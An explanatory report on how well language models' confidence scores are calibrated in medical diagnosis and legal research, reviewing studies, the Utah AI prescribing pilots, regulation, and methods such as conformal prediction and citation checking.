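An average over all of medicine can hide large differences between specialties. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. The models wrote free-text answers that ended with the letter of an option. Semantic entropy, computed from how often each option came up in ten samples, gave the best results overall. The table shows results for two models trained to reason, on questions from six common specialties.

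| Score | DeepSeek-R1-70B: ECE / AUROC | s1.1-32B: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.168 / 0.661 | 0.159 / 0.735 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.097 / 0.686 | 0.128 / 0.773 |
| Features of the written reasoning | 0.014 / 0.793 | 0.039 / 0.769 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.051 / 0.837 | 0.065 / 0.861 |

The third row shows a new method that needs only one response. It counts the tokens, questions and uses of "Wait" in the model's reasoning, all of which may be signs of difficulty. A simple regression, trained on 40% of the questions given to the model, turns these counts into a confidence score. This training also recalibrates the score. The other scores were not recalibrated, so the low ECE does not prove that the counts are a better signal. For s1.1-32B, the probability of the whole answer ranked answers just as well. The method could still suit a clinic that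 can't wait for ten responses.

Accuracy varied widely between specialties. DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly in clinical psychology, 83% in cardiology and 31% in speech-language pathology, where guessing would give 25%. All ten models were close to chance in speech-language pathology. The models may lack the knowledge, or the questions or reference answers may be flawed.

The most accurate model did not always have the best confidence scores. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 89% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the small Llama 3.2 3B ranked its answers best, with the highest AUROC, but it got only 51% of the questions right and its calibration was among the worst.

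Testoni and Calixto also sorted the questions by type: definitions, diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic tests, procedures and other. Models did best on definitions and worst on procedures. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained on biomedical text, had the highest accuracy on procedures, 72%, but its confidence scores for them had the worst calibration and discrimination. A hospital that trusted the model's good average and used it to advise on operations would be relying on its confidence scores where they were weakest. A team therefore needs results for its intended specialty and task, with enough cases in each.

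### When the right answer is missing

To test a model's uncertainty estimates, researchers can also change a question so that the model should be less sure of its answer. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) did this in two ways in *When Confidence Fails*, using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models.

In one experiment, researchers added warnings of increasing strength, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence barely changed. GPT-5's average went from 0.81 without a warning to 0.80 with the strongest one, and GPT-4o's from 0.91 to 0.90. The warnings left the facts and the answer options unchanged, and accuracy did not fall in any consistent way. GPT-5 got 83% right without a warning and 84% with the strongest one. A calibrated model should keep its confidence the same if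 its accuracy stays the same, so this result is not evidence of poor calibration, although the researchers see it as a failure to respond to uncertainty. GPT-4o and the weaker models were overconfident both with and without the warnings.

In the other, more informative experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The results below cover four of the five models and omit Llama 3 8B, whose published figures are inconsistent.

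| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.87 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 1.00 | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o, but less than a quarter of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, compared with over two-thirds of GPT-4o's. An evaluation that counts only abstentions would miss this difference and make GPT-5 look worse. GPT-5's average confidence also fell from 0.81 on the original questions to 0.69 on these. If a clinic had a physician check every answer with a confidence of 0.8 or lower, GPT-5 would get 18.6% of these questions wrong without a check, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

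The new option's wording probably lowered the abstention rates. The questions still contained all their clinical facts and lacked only the right answer. A model able to identify that answer could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false and pick the closest remaining option. "None of these" would have been a fairer choice. High confidence in a wrong option is still a fault, and in a clinic the right diagnosis may not be on the list.

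### Diagnosis in steps

A physician usually starts with several possible diagnoses, called the differential diagnosis, and narrows them down as results arrive. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases that follow this order. The cases came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each model answered questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, with the earlier steps still visible. The researchers ran every case three times.

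Models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where their failure rate was often above 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. If so, a model's confidence would be least trustworthy at the start of a case, when the choice of tests depends on it.

The study does not establish this, because it did not measure confidence and counted a response as a failure unless it included every right option and no wrong one. A model with an 80% chance of judging each of eight options correctly would fail 83% of the time if its errors were independent. Listing one disease too many, a cautious mistake, counted as a failure just as listing a single disease did. Average accuracy over all questions, which seems to allow partial credit, was between 81% and 90%. The researchers also left optional reasoning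 settings off, so the results probably understate what some of these models can do.

*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* supports the narrower claim that early diagnosis is harder. It tested older models on 104 complex cases, presented in stages. Given only the symptoms and physical examination, Claude 3 Opus named the right main diagnosis in 42.2% of cases and o1-preview in 40.2%. Basic laboratory and imaging results raised these figures to 54.5% and 53.9%. A calibrated model's average confidence should have risen by about the same 12 to 14 points. An evaluator could check this with little extra work by asking for a probability at each stage.

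More recent models show a similar gap between recall and judgement. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got perfect scores on the matching questions of a prenatal diagnosis exam. On questions that described a patient, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than a chief physician. Recalibrating a model on the matching questions would therefore make it overconfident on questions about patients. The exam measured accuracy but not confidence. The most recent model whose confidence was measured in the clinical tests described here is GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

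### ConfiDx and the detection of missing evidence

Zhou and colleagues built a system, ConfiDx, that flags a diagnosis when the patient's notes do not contain enough evidence for it. They fine-tuned four open models with 70 billion parameters each, as follows:

1. They collected the official criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormonal system, such as the American Diabetes Association's criteria for type 1 diabetes.
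2. They took hospital notes, removed the diagnosis and had a system of several AI agents mark the evidence for each criterion. People checked samples of this work.
3. In half of the notes, they hid part of the evidence and labelled the note as uncertain. Experts checked that the most likely diagnosis had stayed the same.
4. They trained the models on about 17,000 notes to give a diagnosis, explain it, state whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, name what was missing.

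In one case, the notes suggested acute liver failure but did not establish that the patient had no history of cirrhosis, which is one of the criteria for that diagnosis. ConfiDx gave acute liver failure as the most likely diagnosis and listed a sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis as also possible. Unlike a confidence of 0.7, this output shows a physician that the next step is to check for a history of cirrhosis.

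Before fine-tuning, the models almost never recognised that evidence was missing. Their best score was 0.057, and fine-tuning raised the scores to between 0.594 and 0.658. These appear to be the shares of uncertain notes that the models flagged. If so, the other published scores imply that the best version also flagged about 20% of the complete notes. The average score was 0.471 on six diseases that were not in the training data and 0.497 on notes from another hospital system. The models were much worse at explaining what was missing, scoring at most 0.245 even on diseases in the training data.

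Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with larger commercial models on 35 published case reports. On the 20 reports from one source, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 judged 45% to 65% correctly, and versions of ConfiDx judged 80% to 90% correctly. The best commercial model judged only three fewer reports correctly than the weakest ConfiDx version, and all five commercial models are now out of date.

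In a test on 200 notes, clinicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing ConfiDx's assessment. With its help, clinicians in liver and emergency medicine recognised uncertain cases 10.7% better and explained the uncertainty 26.3% better. Their diagnoses hardly improved, and even without help they did better than ConfiDx in every part of the task.

ConfiDx might also be used to select diagnoses for a second physician to review. In the published counts, it agreed with the clinicians' first diagnosis in 158 cases, and 10 of those diagnoses were wrong. It disagreed in 42 cases, and 28 of those diagnoses were wrong. If a second physician had reviewed only the 42 disagreements, 21% of the total, they would have seen 74% of the errors. That would be an efficient use of the second physician's time, but the result comes from a single group of clinicians, and the second physician would still have to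 find the right diagnosis.

ConfiDx has two limits as an uncertainty estimate. It gives a yes-or-no label instead of a probability, so a hospital cannot set a threshold based on how harmful an error would be. It was also trained on notes from which someone had deliberately removed facts. In real records, a fact may be missing because a physician judged the test unnecessary, so its absence is itself a clue to the diagnosis.

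Another approach changes how a model responds without training it on diagnostic criteria. Lange and colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed BODHI, a framework that encourages a model to hedge and ask for context. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question rose from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. The tests used only written cases. A model that asks a question every time would also score well, so a hospital would need to know how often the system asks when it already has complete information.

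### Prediction sets and referral

Conformal prediction suits differential diagnosis because it returns a set of possible answers. Testoni and Calixto tested it with three 70-billion-parameter models on the six common specialties. They sampled 20 answers per question and aimed for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time.

The last two columns show the results if every set had one or two answers and a clinic let the model decide only the cases with a single-answer set. The highest possible error rate assumes that every set without the right answer contains only one answer.

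| Model | Set coverage | Average set size | Cases decided by the model | Highest possible error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 1.08 | 92% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 | 82% | 8% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 | 60% | 17% |

OpenBioLLM-70B met the 90% target, but it would refer 40% of cases and could still be wrong in 17% of the rest. A hospital would need risk control to limit that error rate.

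Llama 3.1 70B missed the target in every specialty. Testoni and Calixto attribute this to overconfidence, but overconfidence alone should not make conformal prediction miss its target. One possible cause is that the sets contain only answers that came up in the 20 samples, so no threshold can add a right answer that the model never gave. Results for single specialties are less certain because each had at most 145 questions, which gives a margin of error of at least 5 points. OpenBioLLM-70B's 86.2% on infectious diseases could be due to chance.

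### The Utah pilots

Utah lets companies test AI systems that prescribe medicines, under agreements that temporarily waive some state rules. In October 2026, it approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. They review prescriptions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, then check a weekly sample. The level of review depends on how many patients the system has treated, not on its confidence about a particular patient.

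An earlier pilot with the company Doctronic covers renewals of existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, but excludes controlled substances and changes to treatment. The system must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. None of these triggers is a confidence threshold, and the state's rules do not require a confidence score, though Doctronic might use one to decide which cases are complex.

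Like Nolla's, the Doctronic pilot starts with full review by physicians, moves to review after the fact and ends with random samples. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, puts the first stage at 250 patients in total and the second at 1,000, but the law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. A total of 250 patients spread over many drugs would leave only a few cases for each.

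Even with no errors, the early stages can only rule out fairly high error rates. If there are no errors in 100 patients, the formula for certifying a threshold gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. The limit is 1.2% with 250 patients and 0.6% with 500. These limits assume that the reviewing physicians notice every error and that later patients resemble the first ones.

Random checks can't replace referring the least confident cases to a person. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented cases with 110 errors, referring the least confident 15% caught 59 errors, while a random 15% would contain about 17. A prescribing system still needs random checks to estimate its error rate and find mistakes made with high confidence, and a person needs to review the referred cases before the patient gets the medicine.

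The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with its system, separately for renewals it accepted and renewals it refused. Separating them is sensible because, if 95% of requests deserve a renewal, a system that approves everything reaches 95% agreement without checking anything. For the same reason, a high agreement rate is weak evidence that the system recognises difficult cases. If Doctronic also recorded a confidence score for each decision, the state could check whether the scores were lower where physicians disagreed.

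The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, including a check for side effects and new drug interactions. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused because, in April 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) criticized such pilots for moving from continuous to episodic human review. A confidence threshold would partly address this criticism, because physicians would still review uncertain cases after the first stages ended.

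A threshold would not help if the system lacked relevant information and its confidence did not reflect the gap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether renewals should require access to the patient's health record. Without the record, a system may give high confidence to a renewal because the patient forgot to mention another drug. Exams like those in the studies above would not detect this problem because they supply all the facts.

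### What US and EU rules ask for

In the United States, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from the rules for medical devices if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 guidance on this exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that the software point out relevant unknowns, such as missing or corrupted input data. ConfiDx tries to do something similar. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

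The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires makers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of the devices' accuracy. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to state the accuracy a user can expect and the known circumstances that could affect it. Providers also have to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and override its output.

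None of these provisions requires a probability for each patient. A company could state that its system is right 90% of the time and still present its answers to easy and doubtful cases in the same format. A hospital that wants calibrated scores for individual cases therefore has to ask for them when it buys the system, along with results for patients like its own.

### Disputed diagnoses

All these measurements compare a model with a reference diagnosis, which can itself be wrong. Let c be the true probability that the model is right and e the share of references that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent and never coincide on the same wrong diagnosis, then

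measured accuracy = c · (1 − e)

If 10% of the reference answers were wrong, a perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.95 would appear to be right only 85.5% of the time. An evaluator would call it overconfident, and recalibration would lower its scores to match the faulty answers. A model trained on a hospital's past records, however, may repeat that hospital's mistakes and look more accurate than it is.

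When experts disagree on a diagnosis, a model's measured calibration can depend on how the reference answer is chosen. Suppose that for each of 100 patients, three of five specialists favour diagnosis A and two favour B, and a model gives A a probability of 0.6. If the reference is the majority opinion, A is always right and the model looks underconfident by 40 percentage points. If the reference is instead the opinion of one specialist picked at random for each patient, A is right about 60% of the time and the same probabilities look well calibrated.

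In the early tests on open-ended cases, two physicians graded each answer and agreed 93% of the time, and a third settled the disagreements. Grading alone could therefore explain a gap of a few percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, clinicians disagreed with the reference diagnosis in 38 of 200 cases. The clinicians were probably wrong in many of these, partly because half the notes in the dataset had evidence removed, but the reference could be wrong in some.

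A later result, such as a biopsy, can settle some disputes about a diagnosis. However, physicians order biopsies mostly for patients they already suspect of having a serious disease, so a calibration set of only confirmed cases will not represent all the patients the system is used for. An evaluator can instead have several specialists judge each case independently, publish how often they agreed, and report calibration separately for the cases they disputed. For those cases, the share of specialists who favour each diagnosis is a better target than a single label, although it measures expert opinion and not necessarily what the patient has.

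## Uncertainty estimates in law

A confidence score on a legal answer can refer to the answer's citations, its prediction of a court ruling, or its statement of the law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked legal research tools whether employers in the US Sixth Circuit, a region with its own federal appeals court, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. A full answer cites cases, and anyone with a legal database can check whether they exist and support the answer. It may predict how a court would rule in a particular employee's case, which nobody can check until the court decides. It also states what the law requires, and if the courts have not settled the point, competent lawyers may disagree about that even after reading every relevant case.

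These targets need separate estimates. Suppose that 60% of a large court's judges would side with the employee and that three of them, picked at random, hear the case. The probability that at least two favour the employee is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65. The probability that the case cited in the answer is genuine might be 0.99. A tool that shows a single score has to make clear whether it is the 0.99 for the citation, the 0.65 for the ruling or the 0.60 for agreement among judges.

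### Whether cited cases exist and support the answer

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models, all since replaced, about real cases from the three levels of the US federal courts. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time, compared with 88% for Llama 2. The researchers measured a model's confidence by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with its main answer. All four models were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. The table shows GPT-4's results for three of the questions.

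| Question about a case | Supreme Court: wrong / ECE | Appeals courts: wrong / ECE | District courts: wrong / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% / 0.00 | 49% / 0.36 | 83% / 0.13 |
| What is its citation? | 62% / 0.11 | 73% / 0.14 | 61% / 0.10 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% / 0.44 | 95% / 0.35 | 92% / 0.30 |

The zeros in the first row mean little, because the citation in the question already identified the Supreme Court. Dahl and colleagues conclude that calibration is worse for lower courts. When asked who wrote an opinion, however, GPT-4 had a lower ECE for lower courts, although it made more errors. Its sampled answers probably disagreed more often, which lowered its confidence. In an extreme case, PaLM 2 got practically every district court citation wrong but had an ECE of 0.002, because its samples almost never agreed and its confidence was therefore close to 0.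 That low confidence was accurate and would have been a useful warning.

Legal publishers tried to solve the problem with *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a legal database and gives the model the documents it finds. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three such products on 202 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about 33%. When refusals and answers without sources are excluded, the hallucination rates are about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw's tool.

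Some of these errors would pass a check that the cited case exists. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a legal test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that nobody had overruled, but that case described the old test. To catch the error, a lawyer would have had to read the case and know about the 2022 decision.

Models still do badly without a database. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on questions based on 1,000 US court opinions and compared the cases the models named with those the court had cited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.8 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring responses named specific cases instead of abstaining.

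That figure overstates how often models invent cases. A real and relevant case counted as a miss if the court had not cited it. The prompt told models to list cases directly, and the researchers capped responses at 400 tokens, although some courts had cited a dozen cases or more. In a separate test, they also told the models not to guess. Llama 3.1 8B then abstained on 37% of the questions and Mistral 7B on 2%, and neither cited noticeably more of the right cases.

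A model's stated confidence gives little warning that a citation is false. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three models which article of a data-protection law covers a given subject. They named the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the European Union's GDPR. For the Saudi data-protection law, they did so 7% to 40% of the time, with no clear difference between Arabic and English questions. Their average stated confidence was 0.91 for false citations and 0.95 for correct responses. A team that recalibrated these models on GDPR questions would therefore get badly inflated confidence scores for Saudi law.

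Alrajeh concludes that no threshold could separate the two groups without rejecting most correct answers. The averages support this conclusion, but the study gives no AUROC. It is also small, because usage limits on free services cut it from 720 planned responses to 372. Alrajeh recommends looking up every cited article in the official text before showing it to a user. Checking only that the article exists would miss many errors, because the models often cited a real article close to the right one. The software should display the article's text so the user can compare it with the claim.

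Language models invent cases far less often than they did in 2023, but the decline has not been steady. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive versions of ChatGPT by having each draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then looking up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false for early versions based on GPT-3.5, 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures include only cases that do not exist or whose name does not match the citation. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1.

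Even the lowest of these rates is a problem in a long document. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation when the error rate is 1.23% per citation, and a 74% chance when it is 6.57%.

The same researchers tested whether models can find such errors. They planted wrong citations, page numbers, quotations and descriptions in excerpts from real briefs, and let the models search the web and a free database of court opinions. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error, far more than in most filings. If Opus 4.8 raised false alarms at the same rate in a document where 6.57% of citations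 are false, only about 40% of its flags would be correct.

Incomplete databases cause some of the false alarms. Of the 132 genuine citations missing from the free database, GPT-5 flagged 25% as false and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) similarly argues that the hallucination rate a study reports depends on how complete its reference database is.

The earlier cost rule rarely justifies skipping a citation check. Suppose that looking up a case costs 5 and filing an invented one costs 10,000. The confidence threshold is then 1 − 5/10,000 = 0.9995. Showing that a system is that reliable would take 5,990 cases without an error, so looking up every citation costs less. Reading a case to see whether it supports the argument might cost 100, but even then the threshold is 0.99. A confidence score is still useful for deciding which citations to check first.

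### How a court will rule

Once a court has ruled, anyone can compare a forecast with the result. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested models on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The system uses the facts in each judgment to estimate the probability that the Court found at least one violation. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company.

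These predictions are not true forecasts. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) points out that courts often finalise the statement of facts only when they know the outcome, so the wording may reveal it. The dataset also leaves out complaints that never reached judgment, and the Court rejects most complaints before that stage. When a lawyer advises on a new complaint, the chance that the Court will find a violation is therefore much lower than the 89.8% rate in the test cases.

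Saka had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score 200 of the cases, half with a violation and half without. Each model gave a probability for the whole case and a score for every paragraph of the facts. For comparison, a simple program trained on 9,000 earlier cases scored paragraphs by how often certain words occurred. Saka then either averaged the paragraph scores or combined them with formal rules for weighing evidence.

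| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole case | 0.851 | 0.205 |
| GPT-5.5, paragraphs combined by evidence rules | 0.783 | 0.463 |
| Opus 4.8, whole case | 0.830 | 0.158 |
| Opus 4.8, paragraphs averaged | – | 0.160 |
| Opus 4.8, paragraphs combined by evidence rules | 0.816 | 0.457 |
| Word frequencies, paragraphs averaged | 0.837 | – |

With only 200 cases, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the language models did not clearly rank cases better than word counts did. The evidence rules worsened calibration by a much larger amount. A system that gave every case a score of 0 would have an ECE of 0.50 on this sample, so an ECE of 0.457 suggests that most scores had moved close to 0 or 1.

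One of the rules, Dempster–Shafer combination, can leave part of each paragraph's weight undecided. With the word-frequency scores on all 1,000 cases, it had an AUROC of 0.541, and about three-quarters of its confident predictions were wrong. Saka dropped it from the later tests.

### A case in nine paragraphs

Another rule, *Bayesian odds*, starts from the share of cases that end in a violation and adjusts it for each paragraph:

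final odds = B × Πᵢ (oᵢ / B)

Here oᵢ is the odds for paragraph *i* (its score divided by 1 minus its score), and B is the odds for the base rate. With a base rate of 0.898, B is 0.898/0.102 = 8.80.

Saka traces the rule through a real case. An elderly man had a child with a married woman and saw the child regularly until the mother wanted to move abroad. The national courts rejected his paternity claim because he had filed it too late, and did not consider his reasons or the child's interests. The European Court found a violation. Opus 4.8 gave the whole case a probability of 0.70. It scored the first six of the nine paragraphs 0.56, 0.70, 0.81, 0.70, 0.91 and 0.58. The last three, which describe how the national courts refused to weigh the man's circumstances, got 0.97, 0.97 and 0.92.

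All nine scores lean towards a violation, but the formula raises the odds of one only for paragraphs that score above 0.898. The paragraph at 0.56 has odds of 1.27, so it multiplies the overall odds by 1.27/8.80 = 0.14. A paragraph at 0.97 multiplies them by 3.7. Five of the nine paragraphs lower the odds, and the final odds are 0.137, a probability of 0.121, so the formula replaces a correct estimate with a confident but wrong one.

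The formula would be valid if each score already included the base rate of 89.8% and the paragraphs were independent evidence, but neither is likely. Saka had told the models to use the full range from 0 to 1, so 0.56 probably meant weak evidence for a violation. With a base rate of 50%, the same scores give odds of about five million to one in favour of a violation, which is no more believable. The paragraphs are parts of one account, so multiplying their odds counts much of the same evidence several times.

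Saka blames the mismatched base rate and writes that it pulls estimates towards the majority outcome, a violation. In this example, it pulls the estimate away from a violation. On a log-odds scale, the base rate contributes +2.18 and the nine paragraphs contribute −4.16. The proposed correction weakens the evidence from the paragraphs by dividing their contribution by √9 = 3, which gives 2.18 − 1.39 = 0.79, or a probability of 0.688. The plain average of the nine scores is 0.791, so averaging would also have given the right answer.

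A developer including a base rate should apply it only once. A score of 0.70, calibrated on a sample with equal numbers of both outcomes, corresponds to odds of 2.33. If 89.8% of the cases are violations, the base-rate odds are 8.80, and multiplying the two gives odds of 20.5, or a probability of 0.95.

### Deciding which cases need a lawyer

Saka argues that the evidence rules are still useful for *triage*, choosing the cases that a system can decide without a lawyer. The system uses conformal prediction and refers a case to a lawyer if the prediction set contains both outcomes. At a target of 90% on the 200 balanced cases, Opus 4.8 referred 87% of the cases it would have got wrong when it used the evidence rules, compared with 69% when it used its whole-case probabilities.

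But the evidence rules also led the system to refer 79% of all cases, compared with 49% when it used its own probabilities. Referring 79% of cases at random would have caught 79% of the errors on average. By the published figures, Opus 4.8 was wrong in about 22% of the cases it decided with the evidence rules, compared with about 14% of those it decided from its own probabilities.

A tuned version adds recalibration, a separate threshold for each outcome and a test of the error rate. On the full set of 1,000 cases, it decided 14.0% and was right in 96.8% of those. The untuned version decided 29.1% and was right in 85.9% of those. Because 89.8% of the cases were violations, a program that always answers "violation" would decide more cases than the untuned version and be right more often. The tuned version is more accurate than that program, but it leaves 86% of the cases to lawyers. The language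 models had scored only 200 cases, so the test on all 1,000 appears to use the word-frequency scores. It therefore does not show how well a language model would do.

The tuned version is also supposed to keep the error rate below a chosen limit for each outcome. Across 200 random splits of the data, it exceeded the limit in 1.5% of splits for violations, which is acceptable, but in 46% for cases without a violation. Each calibration half contained only about 51 cases without a violation, too few to certify an error rate below 5%, which takes at least 59 cases without an error. A strict test would therefore have made the system refer every case that it would otherwise have labelled "no violation". This is a serious gap, because clients most need a reliable warning when a complaint is likely to fail.

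### Points on which lawyers disagree

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 US appeals in which one of the three judges had dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case, changed the names and presented both sides' arguments as equally strong. Three other models then had to choose which party should win. The researchers asked each question 20 times with identical wording and the temperature set to zero. In theory this makes a model repeat its answer, but small differences in how servers do the calculations may still change it.

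Claude 3.5 changed the winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Newer models have replaced all three. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound reasoning in any of them. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments. In one commercial speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied from run to run.

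This instability measures how close a model is to a tie, and the result depends on the number of runs. A model that picks one party 99% of the time has an 18% chance of picking the other at least once in 20 runs. At 95%, the chance is 64%.

A model can give stable answers that are wrong. Claude 3.5 was the most stable model, but it agreed with the court in only 52.9% of its runs, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o and 46.4% for Gemini 1.5. If Claude 3.5's confidence had been measured by the share of runs that named the same winner, its average confidence would have been at least 94.7%, more than 40 percentage points above its accuracy.

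Instability in a model's answers is also weak evidence that the law is unsettled. All 500 questions had divided the judges, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 89% of them. The three models were also unstable on mostly different questions, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.18. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A lawyer who sees a model change its answer has good reason to distrust it, but can't conclude that courts would disagree.

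Agreement with the court is a doubtful standard here, since a third of the judges on each panel rejected the result. The models also had only five-paragraph summaries, while the judges had the full record. The models agreed with each other in 70% to 79% of comparisons, so the summaries may have favoured one side despite instructions not to.

Philosophers of law dispute whether unsettled legal questions have a right answer. H. L. A. Hart argued that legal rules have an "open texture", so some cases fall outside their settled meaning and the judge has to make a choice. Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies existing law. On either view, nobody can measure the calibration of a model's confidence scores on these questions, because that requires reference answers that evaluators accept. On Hart's view there is no right answer until a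 court decides, and on Dworkin's there is one but no agreed way to check it.

A system can still give useful information about an open question by saying that the courts have not settled it, presenting the best argument for each side and adding a labelled forecast of how a particular court would rule. Meta AI did none of this when it gave 10 out of 10 to its answer on an unsettled point of Indian law. A developer can test whether a system recognises open questions by mixing questions on which courts have split with settled ones and counting how often the system calls each kind open. The settled questions are necessary because a system that calls everything open would otherwise get a perfect score.

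An evaluator could also ask several lawyers the same question and use the share who favour each answer as the target, as with disputed diagnoses. A score of 0.60 would then mean that 60% of lawyers like those on the panel would agree with the answer. This can be measured, although a client may care more about how the judge will rule.

### Document review in litigation

In US lawsuits, each side can demand documents relevant to the dispute, and a company may have a million emails to search. Lawyers used software for these searches long before language models, and they judge the results by checking a sample. The main measure is *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. *Precision* is the share of the documents found that are relevant.

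Sampling became important because lawyers can badly misjudge how complete their searches are. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers search about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%.

In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label some of the documents as relevant or not, and a classifier learns from the labels and ranks the rest. The lawyers read from the top of the ranking until few relevant documents turn up. A federal judge in New York approved the use of this method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. To check the result, the team estimates how much the search missed. With invented numbers:

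1. The software selects 120,000 of 1,000,000 documents, and lawyers confirm that 90,000 of them are relevant. Precision is 75%.
2. The team draws a random sample of 1,500 from the 880,000 documents that the software rejected. Lawyers read them and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. This share is known as the *elusion rate*.
3. If 1% of all rejected documents are relevant, the search missed about 8,800. Recall is 90,000 / (90,000 + 8,800), or about 91%.

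The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.56% to 1.65%, which gives an interval for recall of 86% to 95%. Recall can be poor even when the elusion rate is low if relevant documents are rare. If the search had found only 9,000 relevant documents, the same sample would put recall at about 51%, with an interval from 38% to 65%.

A language model can replace the trained classifier. The lawyers write instructions that describe what counts as relevant, and the model gives each document a label, a short reason and, if asked, a confidence score. The lawyers try the instructions on a sample, compare the model's labels with their own and revise the wording. The final check needs a fresh sample, because the revised instructions may work better on the first sample than on the other documents.

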